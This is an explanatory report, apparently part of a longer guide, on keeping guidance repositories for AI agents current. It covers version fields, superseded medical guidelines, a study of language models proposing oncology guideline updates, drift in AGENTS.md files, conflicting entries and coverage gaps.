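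An agent also can't be relied on to notice outdated advice. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu et al., 2025) paired 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with invented outdated versions. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Retrieving current recommendations made every model better at endorsing current advice, but made two of them worse at rejecting outdated advice.

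### Recording versions and dates

Search by similarity doesn't solve this problem. If a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, both versions are almost equally similar to a question about it. The repository has to record which version is in force, so that a program can remove the others before the search. For the blood pressure advice, the records might look like this:

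| Field | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Start medication at a 10-year risk of 10% or more | Start medication at a 10-year risk of 7.5% or more |
| Risk calculator | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT |
| Applies to | Adults with blood pressure of 130–139/80–89 | Adults with blood pressure of 130–139/80–89 |
| Jurisdiction | United States | United States |
| Status | Superseded in 2025 | Current |
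| Link | Replaced by the new entry | Replaces the old entry |

The new guideline uses a different calculator as well as a different threshold, so an editor who updated only the threshold would create a rule that neither guideline contains.

The link is necessary because dates alone can mislead. As *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) explains, a document may be older than the one it replaces if it takes effect later. In a similar case from *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026), a city's 2023 guideline expired in May 2025 and a separate document from 2024 then applied. The system in that paper records each document's issuer, dates, place in the chain of versions, and scope by geography, time and regulated party. The accepted drawback is that a mistake in one of these fields can remove the right document from the search completely, where an ordinary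 search might only have ranked it too low.

Amendments often change only a few clauses, so *TimelyRAG* (2026) tracks validity clause by clause. This is easier in a repository that already has a separate entry for each recommendation. *VersionRAG* (2025), which stores the history of each document, correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

Maintainers should keep superseded entries, because someone may need to know whether a treatment in 2022 followed the advice of the time. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) tests questions like this with French tax law, where the answer depends on the version in force on a given date. Because superseded entries stay in the repository, a program must check an entry's status each time an agent reads it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) points out that checking provenance isn't enough,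 because a withdrawn policy still comes from a trusted source.

### Whether models can update a guideline

Version fields help only if somebody notices that the advice has changed and writes the new entry, which can take years. A German committee began revising its 2021 guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers, in February 2024 and published the new version in October 2025.

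*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) used this revision to test whether models could identify the updates a guideline needs. The guideline belongs to Onkopedia, the official guideline portal of the cancer and blood disease societies in German-speaking countries. In August 2025, while the committee's drafts were still confidential, the researchers gave two models with web search the 2021 version and asked them what needed updating. They compared the models' proposals with the 30 substantive changes in the published revision.

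| Result | OpenAI o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Changes fully predicted | 11 | 10 |
| Changes partly predicted | 2 | 2 |
| Changes missed | 17 | 18 |
| Score, with half credit for partial predictions | 40% | 36.7% |
| New references found, out of 26 | 3 | 1 |
| Errors in the proposal | 62 | 36 |

A third researcher, who didn't know which model had written which proposal, gave similar scores of 38.3% and 35%. The models picked up major trials and new drug approvals but missed all four changes to radiotherapy. They also tended to overstate the evidence. For example, they predicted that a new drug combination would replace the old one, but the committee listed both as options. They described drugs approved in the US or Japan as the current standard of care, although the guideline was for German-speaking countries. The OpenAI model invented 12 studies.

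This test was hard because the committee had rewritten most of the guideline, and predicting its judgement is harder than deciding whether one new trial affects one entry. Some of the rejected proposals may have been reasonable. Both models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The models were much more accurate when they handled one study at a time. Knauer and colleagues gave them the names of 80 landmark cancer trials and asked for ten details about each, such as the number of participants and the main results. The OpenAI model scored 99.2% with web search. Gemini scored 94.8% with search and 82.3% without, while two small open-weight models scored below 20%. Lesser-known trials might be harder to find. When the OpenAI model had to combine many studies in its proposed update, only 16 of the 26 results it reported were correct (61.5%), with 11 of 13 correct in the first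 half and 5 of 13 in the second.

In the last test, Gemini looked for errors in 28 Onkopedia guidelines that experts had updated in 2025, and the OpenAI model checked Gemini's list. The researchers verified the reports and found a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors per guideline, as well as content errors in most guidelines. None of the content errors put a patient's life in immediate danger, but a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukemia, could make a high-risk patient look low-risk and change the first treatment. Another guideline described a treatment as off-label after regulators had approved that use.

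Each audit cost less than $0.50 and took a person 10 to 15 minutes to verify, which is good value, especially for finding errors that had survived expert review. But the researchers didn't reread the guidelines in full, so they don't know how many errors the models missed, and a guideline may still contain errors even if an audit finds none.

The study supports limited automation, in which a model extracts data from one trial at a time and checks entries for inconsistencies. Experts then decide whether the advice should change and review any revision as they would a new entry. Knauer and colleagues also recommend using models to watch for new evidence, but their results support this less well. The models found at most three of the committee's 26 new references, so maintainers can't rely on such a search alone.

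### Instructions that never matched the code

In software, a program can compare written guidance with the code it describes, so researchers can measure how the guidance becomes outdated. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) did this for 3,602 instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, in 3,346 open-source projects. It checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are, and 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries.

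The statements about location were mostly accurate. The checking program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths, but many of these were examples or placeholders. After reviewing a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% of the statements were wrong. Slightly more than half of those were wrong when written, and the rest became wrong when developers moved or deleted files.

Ghimire and Damian measured drift by following 44,732 statements that were correct when written. Of these, 1,151 (2.6%) became outdated, and developers fixed 61% of those, usually in the same change that moved the code. The others tended to stay wrong, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. The researchers followed each statement for a median of only 1.7 months, so they could hardly have detected slow decay. If the observed rate of about 1% a month continued, roughly 11% of the statements would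 be outdated after a year without repairs.

The rules were much less accurate. The researchers confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. For 26 of them, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One project's rule forbids using the MUI library because the team is removing it, but the code used MUI in 132 places when the rule appeared and still used it in 74 at the end. The rule describes a goal, and an agent that reads it as a fact about the project will find code that contradicts it.

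Ghimire and Damian recommend marking goals as goals, listing the current exceptions, and having a program check the rules whenever the code or the file changes. Marking goals is useful in other repositories too. For example, if a hospital writes down a standard that it hopes to meet next year, an agent needs to know that the equipment for it hasn't arrived yet. Maintainers also need to control who can change these files, because agents act on whatever the files contain and an attacker could tamper with them.

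### When two valid entries disagree

Two current entries can give opposite advice because they apply in different places. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. US guidelines recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75, whatever their calculated risk. The international edition, which follows NICE on this point, doesn't routinely recommend one when that risk is below 10%.

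On 731 pairs of cases like this, the seven models answering from memory scored an average of 11.1 points lower on the international version than on the US one. Giving them the right edition raised their international scores by 18.9 points, while the wrong edition sharply lowered their scores in both settings. A jurisdiction field prevents the agent from using the wrong edition, provided that it also has the patient's location.

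A patient with two conditions is harder, because both entries apply at once. Another case from the same study concerns a 68-year-old man with a painful flare of knee osteoarthritis. He also has high blood pressure, for which he takes lisinopril. Suppose a repository has these two simplified entries:

- **Entry A:** for a painful flare of knee osteoarthritis, offer an anti-inflammatory drug as a tablet or a gel.
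- **Entry B:** for an older patient taking lisinopril for high blood pressure, avoid anti-inflammatory tablets, which can raise blood pressure and damage the kidneys.

The man asks about his knee, so a search based on his question will probably find A and miss B. An agent that follows A could recommend ibuprofen tablets. To avoid this, the agent has to list all his conditions and medicines and search for guidance on each before it chooses a treatment.

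With both entries, the agent can see that A permits tablets or gel and B rules out tablets, which leaves the gel. The study's reference answer is diclofenac gel, along with physical therapy and acetaminophen. A primary care physician and an AI assistant, both with access to the man's full record, also chose a gel.

If A had offered only tablets, no option would have satisfied both entries. Editors can then record in the repository which entry takes priority, as in "if the patient takes lisinopril, follow B", or that the agent should refer the decision to a clinician. They can't do this for every combination, but comparing embeddings can help identify pairs to examine, and experts can start with the common or dangerous ones.

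Without such a record, the agent may choose for reasons unrelated to the patient. In *HealthContradict*, GPT-4o's accuracy with two conflicting documents fell by 13.4 points when the wrong one came first. Guan and colleagues describe a case in which a search returned the right guideline along with other sources, and the model still answered incorrectly, probably because the sources conflicted. When the repository doesn't settle a conflict, the agent should show the user both entries and explain how they differ.

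### When no entry covers the case

A similarity search always returns something, so an agent may not notice when the repository lacks the guidance it needs. It may apply the nearest entry to a case that entry doesn't cover, for instance by using an adult dose for a child.

An agent may also fill a gap in the repository from memory. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls one form of this "correct but unsupported". In its example, a model has a document about Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*, and it correctly answers that he wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. This answer is harmless, but a user can't tell it from one based on the document, and the next answer from memory may be wrong. Agents should therefore label any advice that doesn't come from the repository.

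When a repository has no relevant guideline, returning nothing may be safer than returning a poor match. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites research where an unrelated passage led models, in more than 60% of cases, to disregard an answer they had learned in training.

Models also differ greatly in how often they answer "I don't know". When Guan and colleagues included it as an option in their questions, GPT-4o chose it 36.7% of the time. GPT-5 chose it only 2.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 never did, even though each chose outdated advice on at least 15% of the questions.

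Guidance may exist even when a search finds nothing useful. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five topics from BMJ Best Practice for each case. Its choices included the right topic in 97.3% of treatment cases, but in only 56.1% of cases where it first had to diagnose the patient.

A repository can include entries that state what it doesn't cover. An invented example might read: "Dose for children under 12: not covered. Editors searched in June 2026 and found no adequate evidence. Ask a pediatric specialist." A search for a child's dose could find this entry instead of the adult dose. Maintainers can use the date to decide when to search again, and readers can tell that experts looked for an answer and couldn't find one, rather than that nobody has examined the question. These studies didn't test such entries, but models follow supplied text so readily that an instruction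 to stop and ask has a good chance of working.
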